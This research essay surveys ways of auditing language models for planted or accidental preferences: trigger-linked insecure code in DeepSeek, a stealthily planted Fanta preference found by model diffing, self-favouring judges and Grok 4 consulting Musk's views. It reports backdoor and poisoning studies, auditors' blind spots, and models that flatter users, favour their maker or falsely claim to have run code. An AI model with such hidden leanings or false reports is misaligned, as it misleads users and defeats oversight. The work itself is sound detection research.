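When a trigger is an ordinary topic, finding it does not show that someone planted it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the security company's tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, on 50 coding tasks. With no extra context, 19% of the model's code had serious vulnerabilities. The figure was 27.2% when the instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, although the location had no bearing on the tasks. That comparison alone is weak evidence, because it rests on 250 answers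 and CrowdStrike tried 121 such settings. But mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

An auditor who expected sabotage could easily take this for a backdoor. CrowdStrike's researchers think it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. They find it more plausible that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line taught it to associate the groups with bad things, and that this association affected its code. They could not check because they had no access to the training process.

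Companies can also act as accidental triggers. In *Propaganda via AI?*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) gave five models 360 prompts on sensitive topics, six times each, and flagged cases in which one model's answers were uniform and unlike the others'. In one of the highest-scoring cases, Mistral-7B consistently presented Tesla's corporate governance in a positive light. They call such cases semantic backdoors, a term they define to include biases from lopsided training data, and they concede that these are hard to tell from malicious backdoors. They offer no evidence that anybody planted the favourable view of Tesla. Their method would also miss a model that recommends a brand in 25% of its answers, since those answers aren't uniform.

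Even when someone planted a trigger deliberately, the range of topics that set off the behaviour is a poor guide to what they intended. In ToxScreen, a backdoor built around phrases for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases. An auditor who discovered it through Trump's name could easily misidentify the target.

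## A planted preference for Fanta, found by comparing a model with its original

An auditor who has both a suspect model and its original can look for a leaning without first guessing the brand. *Distill to Detect*, by Shayan Talaei, Abhinav Chinta and colleagues at Stanford, the University of Texas and Cisco, tests one way to do this. The researchers trained a preference for the soft drink Fanta into Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, and then had AI agents look for it. They chose Fanta because it wasn't one of the original model's dominant preferences, so a strong liking for it had to come from their training. They also planted a preference for owls in a separate copy.

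The researchers measure a planted preference in two ways. They ask the model 50 questions about the topic, such as which soda is its favourite, and call the share of answers that contain the word "Fanta" the bias preference rate. The bias leakage rate is the same share for 60 open-ended questions about other subjects. They call a model stealthy if its preference rate has risen but its leakage rate has not. The version they gave the agents named Fanta in 50% of its answers to the preference questions and almost never mentioned it elsewhere.

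Most brand leanings would be stealthy in this sense even if nobody tried to hide them, because a model asked about tax wouldn't normally mention vacuum cleaners. But a preference rate of 50% is much easier to notice than a rise in a brand's share from 20% to 25%.

### How the method works

The auditor starts with the original model and leaves its weights unchanged. In front of every input, the auditor places a cartridge, a small block of adjustable numbers that influences the model much as a short hidden preface would. The suspect and the original with its cartridge then process the same 5,000 everyday instructions, which have nothing to do with the planted preference. A training program adjusts the cartridge to minimise

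L(α) = E_x [ D_KL( π_S(· | x) ‖ π_α(· | x) ) ]

Here x is a prompt, α stands for the numbers in the cartridge, π_S gives the suspect's probabilities for what comes next, and π_α gives those of the original with the cartridge. E_x is the average over prompts. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

D_KL = Σ_y π_S(y | x) log [ π_S(y | x) / π_α(y | x) ]

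The sum runs over every possible continuation y and is zero if the two models agree exactly. The program makes the original model's probabilities match the suspect's as closely as the cartridge allows.

The training that planted the preference for Fanta also slightly changed the model's probabilities on other subjects, so everyday instructions can reveal the preference. In an answer about gardening, for example, "Fanta" might become ten times as likely and still almost never appear.

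The method depends on the cartridge being too small to copy every difference between the two models. Talaei and colleagues assume that some of these differences are coherent, pushing the same few words up on many prompts, while the rest are scattered and vary from prompt to prompt. On unrelated subjects, some of the scattered changes push the favoured word back down, masking the preference. Training reduces the average gap most when the cartridge's limited capacity is used for the recurring pattern. The auditor then questions the resulting copy, which has the preference but lacks much of the masking, so it talks about Fanta more freely than the suspect does.

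Measurements on the owl model support this account. The eight strongest components of the difference between the suspect and the original contained 86% of the shift towards owl-related words, but only 51% of the total difference. Cartridge size also had the effect the theory predicts. Among cartridges equivalent to 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens, the 16-token one amplified the preference most. Smaller ones could not hold the whole preference, and larger ones also began to copy the masking.

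A real auditor would not know the best size in advance. The researchers suggest trying all five and taking the strongest result, but running five tests makes a false finding more likely.

### What the auditing agents found

Two AI agents questioned the models. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, has one language model hold conversations with the model being tested while another judges the transcripts. Its standard scenarios test for harmful conduct such as deception, so Talaei and colleagues rewrote them so that the first model asks short questions about preferences, each in a new conversation.

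The other agent comes from *AuditBench*, for which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours to test auditing tools. Their investigator agent chats with a model, can use other tools, and then guesses the planted behaviour.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the cartridge with two larger alternatives, a LoRA adapter (a set of small trainable matrices that modify the model's weights) and a full copy of the original in which every weight could change. Each agent ran 30 sessions per model, and a session counted as a success only if the agent named the specific preference.

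| Preference and agent | Suspect itself | With cartridge | With LoRA | Full copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanta, Petri | 33% | 100% | 47% | 47% |
| Fanta, AuditBench | 17% | 67% | 20% | 40% |
| Owls, Petri | 37% | 70% | 10% | 17% |
| Owls, AuditBench | 13% | 30% | 6% | 11% |

The improvement on Fanta is very unlikely to be due to chance. The AuditBench result for owls is weaker, since a rise from four to nine successes in 30 could easily be luck.

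The agents also had some help. Petri's instructions stated that the model had a planted preference, and two of the five versions listed drinks, brands and animals among the things to ask about, although the paper states elsewhere that neither agent received even a nearby category. The instructions were the same before and after amplification, so the comparison between the columns is fair. An auditor who did not know whether the model had a planted preference would probably do worse.

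Such an auditor would also have to deal with false findings. In about a quarter of the sessions, the agent reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy that nobody had planted, and in about 60% of those cases it reported nothing else. Talaei and colleagues therefore look for a preference that many sessions agree on rather than treating one positive session as proof. They report no results for a model with innocent fine-tuning, so the method's rate of false alarms is unknown.

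### How far the result generalises

The larger add-ons learned the preference almost as well as the cartridge did. When asked about soft drinks, the copy with the cartridge named Fanta 80% of the time, the copy with LoRA 70% and the full copy 74%. But the larger add-ons also learned the suspect's tendency not to mention Fanta elsewhere, so the agents had little more to find than before.

But capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because the researchers tried LoRA adapters of many sizes, and even the smallest raised Petri's success rate only to 37%. They attribute the gap between that and the 100% result to a close match between the cartridge and the way they had planted the preference, so the test favored the tool. They expect weaker amplification if an attacker spreads the preference over many unrelated changes.

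The result held up well within that setting. When the researchers planted both preferences again with different wording, the cartridge raised Petri's success rate from 30% to 100% for Fanta and from 20% to 100% for owls. They also trained an owl model further on maths problems, which raised its maths test score from 68.5% to 78.5%. The preference survived, and Petri found it in 28 of 30 sessions with the cartridge.

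The method worked less well on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model from another family. There the cartridge raised Petri's success rate from 8% to 47% for Fanta and from 12% to 40% for owls.

### Whether the auditor needs to know the subject

Talaei and colleagues argue that, without knowledge of the topic, "no detection method can reliably surface a stealth preferential bias", whether it examines text, internal activity or weights. Taken literally, this claim would rule out their own method, so they presumably mean earlier methods. But they compare theirs only with agents that ask questions, not with any earlier method that looks inside a model.

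Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) report a counterexample in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They examined a model that others had trained to favor cats. An AI agent identified the preference from differences between the model's internal activity and that of the original, without asking any questions or receiving any hints about the subject.

For brands, the claim has a more basic problem because an auditor can list the possible subjects. The Qwen model with the planted preference named Fanta in 82% of its answers to questions about soft drinks, so asking a few such questions would have made the preference obvious. Yet Petri identified it in only 8% of sessions.

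Suppose the original model names Fanta in 5% of such answers and the suspect model names it in 50%. About 60 answers from each model would be enough to detect the increase, even after correcting for testing 10,000 brands. Without using a cartridge, an auditor could cover 1,000 product categories with 120,000 answers, which would cost $600 at half a cent each.

AuditBench provides some evidence that ordinary questions can reveal commercial behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent reliably identified one of the 14 planted behaviours, a subtle tendency towards self-promotion, through chat alone, because it appeared in ordinary answers. Across all the behaviours, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which sampled raw text continuations from many different starting points. Giving the agent transcripts from Petri's standard scenarios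 lowered its success rate to 30.9%, partly because it followed leads from Petri at the expense of its own questions.

The questions have to cover the right subject, though. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares models by having a language model describe how their answers differ. This method revealed undocumented changes between two releases of Google's Gemini but missed a planted assumption about the user's gender, which rarely affected the answers to the 1,000 everyday prompts in the test. A general sample of conversations could miss a brand leaning in the same way if few of them were about shopping.

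Talaei and colleagues' argument is stronger for preferences that no list is likely to include, such as favouritism towards an obscure politician or a small supplier of hospital beds. In those cases, a method that suggests a subject to check is valuable. The auditor can then ask the suspect model about that subject and count the answers. This second step is necessary because the cartridge changes the rate. The amplified copy named Fanta 80% of the time, while the model that people would use named it 50%.

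### Other ways to compare a model with its original

The method that found the love of cats is called the Activation Difference Lens. It runs both models on the opening words of 10,000 random web texts and averages the differences in their internal activity. The auditor can translate the average into related words, or add a stronger version of it to the model and read what the model writes. Minder and colleagues applied it to 33 models with narrow extra training. An agent given the results identified the broad subject of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only question the models.

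This success depends on how narrow the training was. When the researchers mixed the special examples with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents no longer identified the subject reliably. Many test models used in auditing research may therefore be unrealistically easy to audit. A company that planted a brand preference during its normal assistant training would mix it with a lot of other material, even if it wasn't trying to hide anything.

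In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare the models' output scores instead. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, they subtract the original model's score for every possible next token from the suspect model's score, and list the 100 tokens with the largest increases. They then count how often each token appears on these lists. This method held up better when the training included unrelated text. In a 70-billion-parameter model with 52 planted biases, also trained to hide them, the most frequent tokens pointed to at least a third of the biases. For example, "chocolate" came near the top because one bias was to put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. A planted brand could appear in the same way, especially if its name is a single token. The method requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

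Another approach uses the difference in probabilities to generate text. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, start both models on an almost empty prompt such as "The" and choose each next token according to

log p = (1 + β) log p_suspect − β log p_original + constant

Suppose the suspect gives a token a probability of 2% and the original gives it 1%. With β set to 1, the token's weight before rescaling is 0.02² / 0.01, or 4%. Over many tokens, this weighting brings out whatever the suspect learned after the two models diverged. In 16 of 20 cases, the method recovered specific false facts from the training documents, such as names and numbers.

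The comparison also turned up a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, whom nobody had meant to plant. She kept appearing in the output, whether the subject was baking, drug approval or Roman concrete. The language model that wrote the training documents had repeatedly invented her, and she appeared in about 25% to 56% of the documents for four of the five subjects. Brzozowski and colleagues could explain this because they had the documents. An auditor without them could easily have concluded that someone had secretly trained the model to promote her.

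Traces of a subject in a model may not show whether the model favours or dislikes it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained models on the output of other models told to love owls, hate them or just think about them. In all three cases, the trained models' internal representations of unrelated pictures moved towards owls by a similar amount. But when asked for a favourite animal, the models trained on output from an owl lover named owls in 9% of answers, while those trained on output from an owl hater never did. If a comparison turns up the word "Fanta", the auditor still has to check whether the model recommends the drink or disparages it.

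Haselhorst and colleagues search for triggers with activation-matched fine-tuning, which trains a clean model to match the suspect. This method is poorly suited to finding brand leanings because the clean model can learn the leaning too, and Haselhorst and colleagues exclude behaviour without a narrow trigger from its scope. The cartridge method also trains a clean model to imitate the suspect, but the auditor wants the copy to learn the preference and questions the copy to find it.

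### When there is no clean original

All these comparisons need a version of the model without the planted preference. A firm that pays a contractor to fine-tune an open model has the original, so it can run any of the comparisons. A customer who uses a private model through a company's service usually has neither the original nor the detailed probabilities that the cartridge method requires. Even the developer may lack a clean version if the preference entered during the first stage of training. Versions saved after that would contain the same preference, so subtracting one from the final model would remove the evidence.

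An auditor can sometimes use an earlier version of the model in place of the exact original. Minder and colleagues repeated part of their test with the base model, from before its training as an assistant, and their agent identified planted facts about as well as it had with the exact original. But the planted material in these models was narrow enough to stand out against all the changes from assistant training, and a small leaning might not stand out in the same way.

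An auditor can also compare the suspect with a model from another family. In Haselhorst and colleagues' work, the reference model need not share the suspect's origins. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a tool that looks for internal features present in one model but missing from another with a different design. The paper presents the tool as a first step and says its findings need checking by other methods. The less closely related the reference model is to the suspect, the more innocent differences the auditor has to rule out, and rival companies' models already differ on most brands.

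Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, can do without a reference model altogether. They train the suspect on blatant examples of a behaviour while allowing only a small fraction of an adapter's parameters to change. If the model already has a hidden tendency towards the behaviour, it should learn it more easily than behaviours it doesn't have. The score is

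R = (strength of the behaviour after limited training) / (strength after training the whole adapter)

They tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is known to sometimes claim it has run code when it has not. With 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for false claims about running code. It was 0.00 for lashing out at the user and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that a large search had not found in the model.

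An auditor could adapt this method to shopping by training the suspect model to promote each of ten vacuum cleaner brands and seeing which one it learns to promote most easily. Nobody seems to have tested the method on brands, and a model would probably also learn quickly to promote a brand it already recommends for good reasons. Kane and colleagues caution that they have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

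Even an auditor who has a clean original for comparison has to test the suspect model in the form that customers use. Companies often compress a model's weights to run it more cheaply, and *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) reports that this can change a trained-in preference. Its experiments compare each model with neutrally trained controls compressed in the same way, so that the effect of compression on ordinary answers is not mistaken for a preference.

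### Weak leanings and honest ones

The Fanta preference was strong, and the cartridge method is better at catching strong preferences. If the original model picks a certain brand 20% of the time in answer to a shopping question and the suspect picks it 50% of the time, the divergence D_KL between their choices is about 0.22. The divergence falls to about 0.007, one-thirtieth as much, if the suspect picks it only 25% of the time. A cartridge with room for only the largest differences could easily leave out the weaker preference.

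Talaei and colleagues acknowledge that a bias may be too weak to amplify, but add that a deviation that small is unlikely to affect behaviour much. That may be true of a single conversation, but across a whole market a seller can profit from a rise of five percentage points. For a leaning of that size, counting answers to shopping questions is the more dependable test. The experiments also used models of only 3 and 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the cartridge would work on the leading commercial assistants, which are far larger.

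A stronger signal would still not show that the preference is unwarranted. Suppose a company fine-tunes its assistant on the latest product tests, and one vacuum cleaner brand has improved enough to win most of them. The assistant's new preference for that brand would be coherent across many prompts, like the planted preference for Fanta, so the cartridge would retain it too. The amplified copy would praise the brand more often, and an agent told to look for a planted preference might well report one.

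## Brand tastes that nobody planted

Ordinary models have strong brand preferences too, so an auditor without a clean original to compare against can't assume that a strong preference was planted. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, questioned 102 models from all the major developers about 42 product categories, from soda to cloud computing.

### Naming a brand and picking one

Parikh asked each model three separate questions about each category, which were to name a brand, to choose one and to recommend one. In a fourth version, the model first gave its recommendations freely and then answered "Which one would you pick?" Each model answered the first three questions eight times and the two-step version four times.

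| What the model was asked to do | Answers that match the brand the same model usually names | Categories (out of 42) where the models' most common brand differs from the one they name |
|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 89% | none |
| Choose a brand | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend a brand | 57% | 16 |
| Give recommendations, then pick one | 31% | 26 |

The models name Nike when asked for a running shoe brand, but they pick Brooks when choosing one. The same happens with Chrome and Firefox, Delta and Singapore Airlines, and WhatsApp and Signal. In general, the models name market leaders but mostly pick smaller brands with a specialist following, plus a few premium ones such as Hermès.

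The market leader still appears in the answers. The brand a model usually names is in 83% of its lists of recommendations, and when listed, it comes first 60% of the time. But the model then picks it from only 37% of those lists, not much more than the 30% expected from a random draw.

Models from different companies shift to recommending the same new brands, and Brooks would have had to pay nearly every developer to produce this pattern. An auditor who tested only one model wouldn't see the pattern and might wonder whether Brooks had paid for the recommendation.

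### Where the taste forms

Parikh traced the change in three open models, OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Tulu 3 8B, whose developer publishes a copy after each stage of training. The models already link certain brands to advice after the first stage. When Tulu's base model continued the sentence "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", it wrote Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts. After "A well-known web browser is", it wrote Chrome in 10.

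To compare later stages, Parikh gave the model from each stage a list of three brands and recorded the probability that it would pick each brand. Fine-tuning on example answers left the balance between the named brand and the picked brand roughly unchanged. The balance shifted at the next stage, preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better ("chosen") and the other as worse ("rejected"). *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that Tulu 3's developers started from 271,000 prompts and had another company's model, GPT-4o, score the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one.

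The three models use a common method called direct preference optimization. It gives each answer y an implicit score

r(y) = β ln [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

Here π(y) is the probability that the model now gives this answer, π_ref(y) is the probability before this stage began, and β controls the strength of the training. The training program adjusts the weights to minimise

−ln σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

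where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one, so the model learns whatever tends to distinguish the two.

At this stage the picked brand gained 11 points on the named brand in Tulu, 16 in the larger OLMo model and 24 in the smaller one. Reinforcement learning, the final stage, left the balance about the same. In one check, however, Parikh sampled answers from OLMo 3 7B instead of reading probabilities, and the shift appeared only in the final stage.

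The models can't have learned these picks from examples of brands, because the data contain almost none. Parikh searched 260,000 of OLMo 3's answer pairs for advice requests in the 26 categories where the brand changes. The chosen answer led with the picked brand three times, and the rejected answer once. The shift extends beyond brands. When asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B picked pesto 5% of the time as a base model and 67% after preference optimization, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%.

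### Whose taste it is

Parikh suspects that the taste comes from the models that judge which answers are better. Tulu 3 can be used to test this because it had a single judge, GPT-4o. In categories where GPT-4o and Tulu's base model favour different brands, preference optimization moved Tulu's pick towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 points, with a 90% interval from 2 to 14.

This is suggestive but fairly weak evidence. Parikh questioned the current release of GPT-4o, not the version that scored the answers. GPT-4o also probably shares many of its tastes with other models, so it's hard to tell from the test whether the move was towards the tastes of GPT-4o as the judge or towards the brands that models in general come to prefer.

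OLMo 3 had no single judge. Half of its pairs automatically rank an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, above one from a tiny model of the same family. Parikh found no clear shift in either OLMo model towards the brands Qwen3-32B favours.

There is stronger evidence that another trait can spread this way. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. In OLMo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference optimization, although the researchers found no examples of this behaviour in the data. Qwen3-32B gives in about 22 times as often as the tiny model, and training only on pairs that favoured Qwen3-32B's answers over the tiny model's produced a rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels to favour the tiny model's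 answers, the rate fell to 0.6%. The texts were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from whose answers the training rewarded.

Blank and colleagues also tried to remove the responsible examples, but deleting as many as 60,000 had little effect. If brand tastes spread in the same way, which remains unproven, inspecting the data might not reveal whether a developer had picked a judge for its good scores or for its brand preferences.

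### What finding a leaning proves

Suppose an auditor flags any model that picks a different brand from the one it usually names. Models in Parikh's panel did this in 69% of their picks. If one model in 100 has a planted preference in the category, and the test catches every such model, a flag raises the probability that a model has one from 1% to about 1.4%.

Comparing the suspect model with an earlier version is better, but only if the two versions are close enough. If the earlier version predates preference optimization, an auditor could find a shift of 11 to 24 points towards certain brands even though nobody planted one. That is several times the five-point leaning in the vacuum cleaner example.

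### Comparing a suspect with its peers

If innocent models share their tastes, an auditor can look for preferences that the suspect does not share. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, offers a simple way to score this. The census put 96 requests such as "Name a tree" to 105 models, eight times each. It scores each answer a by how surprising it is, given the answers of all the other models:

s(a) = −log₂ [ (count(a) + 1) / (N + V) ]

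Here count(a) is how often the other models gave the answer a, N is the total number of their answers, and V is the number of different answers in the category. The result is in bits, and each extra bit means the answer is half as likely.

Suppose 104 peers each recommend a vacuum cleaner eight times, giving 832 answers that name, say, 20 brands. A brand named in 166 answers scores 2.4 bits, and one named in only 8 scores 6.6. A suspect that always recommends the rare brand would stand out in this category. But averaged over 96 categories, the extra 4.2 bits would add only 0.04 to its score, which is small compared with the range of 1.00 to 5.30 among models in the census. The auditor therefore has to examine each category separately.

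An unusual answer may have an innocent cause. Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" all eight times it was asked to name a cheese, while most models say cheddar, but presumably nobody planted that preference.

Small leanings are harder to find by comparing a model with its peers. Suppose ten peers recommend a brand in 20% of their answers on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points between models. A suspect model would have to recommend it in about 39% of its answers to stand out at 5% significance, so one that does so in 25% would not. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the spread comes from real differences between the models rather than from chance. The comparison could therefore expose a preference as strong as the one planted for Fanta, but would usually miss a rise of five points.

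It also misses any leaning that the peers share. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) asked seven models from six companies to write code for tasks that need an outside service, such as speech recognition. All seven relied heavily on a few providers, most often Google and Amazon. For speech recognition, more than 78% of the programs used Google's services. Sometimes the models replaced the service in a user's code without being asked. These models are now old, but the results show that a whole group can favour the same companies.

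Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, put 2,070 questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in March 2025 and found that all three leaned towards American brands. For example, they all favoured American running shoes over European and Asian ones, although the ten best-selling brands were four American, three European and three Asian. The tilt was generally weaker in DeepSeek, which is Chinese, but because the models share it, comparing them only with one another would make a large part of it look normal. The questions were all in English, which may have contributed to the result.

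Sales figures provide an outside reference, but they don't measure quality. A brand can sell well because it is cheap or widely stocked, so a model's recommendations may be better advice where they differ from the sales ranking.

Models can come to share a leaning innocently when their developers train on the same web pages or use the same judge models. Someone who planted a preference in a widely used source could spread it to many models in the same way. Comparing those models with one another would not reveal the preference, because they would all share it.

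### Favour towards a model's own maker

A company that makes a model is an obvious possible beneficiary, and here Parikh found a very large difference. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Anthropic's assistant, Claude, in 92% of their answers. Other companies' models named it in 15%. (Parikh used Claude to help run and write up the study.)

However, companies' models don't favour everything their makers sell. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and its Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did. Zhang and colleagues also found that DeepSeek's model used Google's services in 98.6% of its speech recognition programs, so a Google model that recommends Google's speech recognition isn't necessarily favouring its maker.

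In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and had other models rate how favourable each answer was. A simple average of these ratings would mislead, because some models are more favourable to every company and some companies have worse scandals. They therefore estimated how much more favourable a company's models were to their own maker than one would expect from how those models treated other companies and how other models treated that maker.

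On a scale where 0 is impartial and 1 is complete favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The results for Google, Meta and Alibaba were consistent with zero. An auditor could make the same comparison for products by checking whether a company's assistant favours the company's goods more than rival assistants do.

The design can show that a model favours its maker, but not why. Finke and Casper suggest that the company might have intended it, that it might be a by-product of other training choices, such as using text written by employees, or that the model might have developed its own goal of protecting its maker. For all four companies whose models showed a clear effect, the newest model was the least biased. That could mean the problem is shrinking, or that newer models are better at recognising a test.

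### Telling a model that it is someone else

Claude models may recommend Claude because it is their own brand or because they judge it to be the best, and counting more answers won't show which. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) separates the two explanations by changing which model a system believes it is.

The first test was a word game. The model receives a list of good and bad words, such as "love" and "war", and must assign each one to one of two names. On the ChatGPT website, 98% of GPT-4o's assignments favoured GPT over Gemini. Through OpenAI's programming interface for software developers, the figure was 53%, close to the 50% that would show no preference.

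The researchers traced the difference to the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before a conversation. The website's system prompt identifies the model as ChatGPT. Without that prompt, GPT-4o was unsure which model it was and sometimes said it was Claude. An audit through the programming interface could therefore miss a preference that users of the website encounter.

Lehr and colleagues then wrote their own system prompts. Some gave the model's true identity, and others identified it as a rival company's model. The table shows how often the model's word assignments favoured its real maker.

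| Model and comparison | Told the truth | Told it was the rival model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Google | 98% | 10% |
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Anthropic | 91% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over OpenAI | 85% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over Anthropic | 74% | 13% |

In every row, the model's preference shifted toward the company it was told had made it, although only slightly in the third. The two companies (OpenAI and Google), the model's weights and the questions were the same in both columns, so a judgment of merit should not have changed. The shift must therefore come from the identity in the prompt, which is why the experiment separates loyalty from merit better than counting does.

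Some preferences did stay the same when a model was given another model's identity. Gemini favoured Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, over OpenAI's Sam Altman in 96% of its assignments when told that it was Gemini, and in 95% when told that it was ChatGPT. The identity it was given therefore doesn't explain that preference.

The effect also appeared in business advice. GPT-4o used a seven-point scale to rate two versions of a proposal for security software, one built on GPT and the other on Gemini. When told it was ChatGPT, it gave 5.74 to the GPT version and 5.62 to the Gemini version. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 5.60 and 5.88. In 20 of 24 such tests, which covered hiring, security software and medical chatbots, the models favoured the option linked to their assigned identity.

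One objection is that the models were only playing a part. Lehr and colleagues told the models to be neutral and unbiased, which barely changed the results. This is a weak check in the word game, because the model has to assign every word to one side or the other. The business ratings are more convincing, since the model could have given both options the same score. Even so, a model might play the part of a ChatGPT that honestly believes its own products are better.

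### What an identity swap leaves open

A brand preference that changes with the identity a model is given may not have been planted. Lehr and colleagues also told models that they were Kingo, a made-up model from a made-up company called Ramp AI, and the models then preferred Ramp AI. Nobody could have trained them to be loyal to a company that doesn't exist. The simplest explanation is that models tend to favour whatever they take to be themselves, although a developer could have encouraged that tendency on purpose.

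A preference that survives an identity swap may still have been planted. A planted liking for Fanta doesn't depend on who made the model, so it should survive the swap just as an honest judgment would. The test can detect a company promoting itself through its own assistant, but it is much less useful for detecting a vacuum cleaner manufacturer that has tampered with someone else's.

More recent experiments partly support the results. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rate sets of story ideas picked by themselves or by other models. All the ideas came from the same prewritten list, so no model could recognise its own style. Without labels, the models showed no general preference for their own picks after the researchers controlled for quality. But all ten rated a set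 higher when told it was their own, whether or not that was true. The average difference was about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

Models can also show favouritism without any label. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models rank one another's answers to 620 medical questions with the names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. They all ranked the same text, so the quality of the answer can't explain the gap. Revealing the names made the bias slightly smaller. The models may have been responding to a familiar style, even without knowing whose answer it was. An identity swap would miss this kind of favouritism.

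A model's preference for its own name can also reflect that name's reputation rather than loyalty. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), three models chose among texts written by all three. With accurate labels, Claude chose its own text 60% of the time, but the other two models also chose Claude's text most often, so the 60% doesn't by itself show self-preference. Gemini chose its own text 45% of the time without labels, but only 11% when the texts carried the models' names.

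Parikh does not report an identity swap for the question about AI assistants, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 92% and 15% would remain if Anthropic's models were told that they came from another company.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views

In July 2025, within days of its release, Grok 4 was found to look up Musk's views when answering some political questions. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) describes a test by the data scientist Jeremy Howard in which 54 of the 64 citations in an answer about Israel and Palestine concerned Musk's views.

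Willison (2025), in the blog post *Grok*, got a similar result by asking whom Grok supported in the conflict. Willison could find this leaning without collecting a thousand answers because Grok displayed a summary of its reasoning, which included a search for Musk's posts on the subject. A model that leans towards a vacuum cleaner brand would usually not display such evidence.

The system prompt that Grok gave Willison contained no instruction to consult Musk. Willison's best guess was that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for its own opinion because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. Changing the question from "who do you support" to "who should one support" led Grok to search more widely and give a longer answer comparing both sides, which was evidence for this guess. But Grok's behaviour varied between runs, and another user saw it search for its own earlier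 statements instead.

xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later. It said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said in order to align itself with the company. It added a line to the system prompt telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The prompt also said that a fix to the underlying model was on the way, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025). This suggests that xAI thought the cause lay at least partly in the weights.

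The identity experiments make xAI's account more plausible, because they show that a model can favour its maker even when nobody has named the maker as a beneficiary. They don't confirm it, since deliberate training could have led to the same searches. Outsiders also had some reason to doubt the account. Finke and Casper note that xAI's head of engineering acknowledged in 2025 that someone had changed Grok's system prompt to turn away queries that surfaced sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

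## The same product under another brand name

To look for a leaning that an outside manufacturer has planted, an auditor can run a name-swap test. The auditor shows the model the same product information under different brand names and checks whether its recommendation changes. The model's own identity stays the same, because swapping it is little help in finding this kind of leaning.

### From résumés to product pages

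Social scientists developed the test to study discrimination in hiring, at first mainly in Britain. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered over 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a White-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Applicants with White-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with African-American-sounding names about 15. A White-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience did.

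In ordinary employment data, a gap like this could reflect something employers saw and researchers didn't. Here the researchers assigned names to the résumés at random, so the names must have caused the gap.

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 job applications to 108 large companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average. The effect was uneven. A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost replies, and the researchers could identify 23 companies that discriminated. An auditor of brands should likewise look at each brand's result as well as the average.

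### Five product pages, one of them under a false name

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) apply the test to shopping advice in *The Popular Get More Popular*. Their standard of fairness is "equal rank at equal content".

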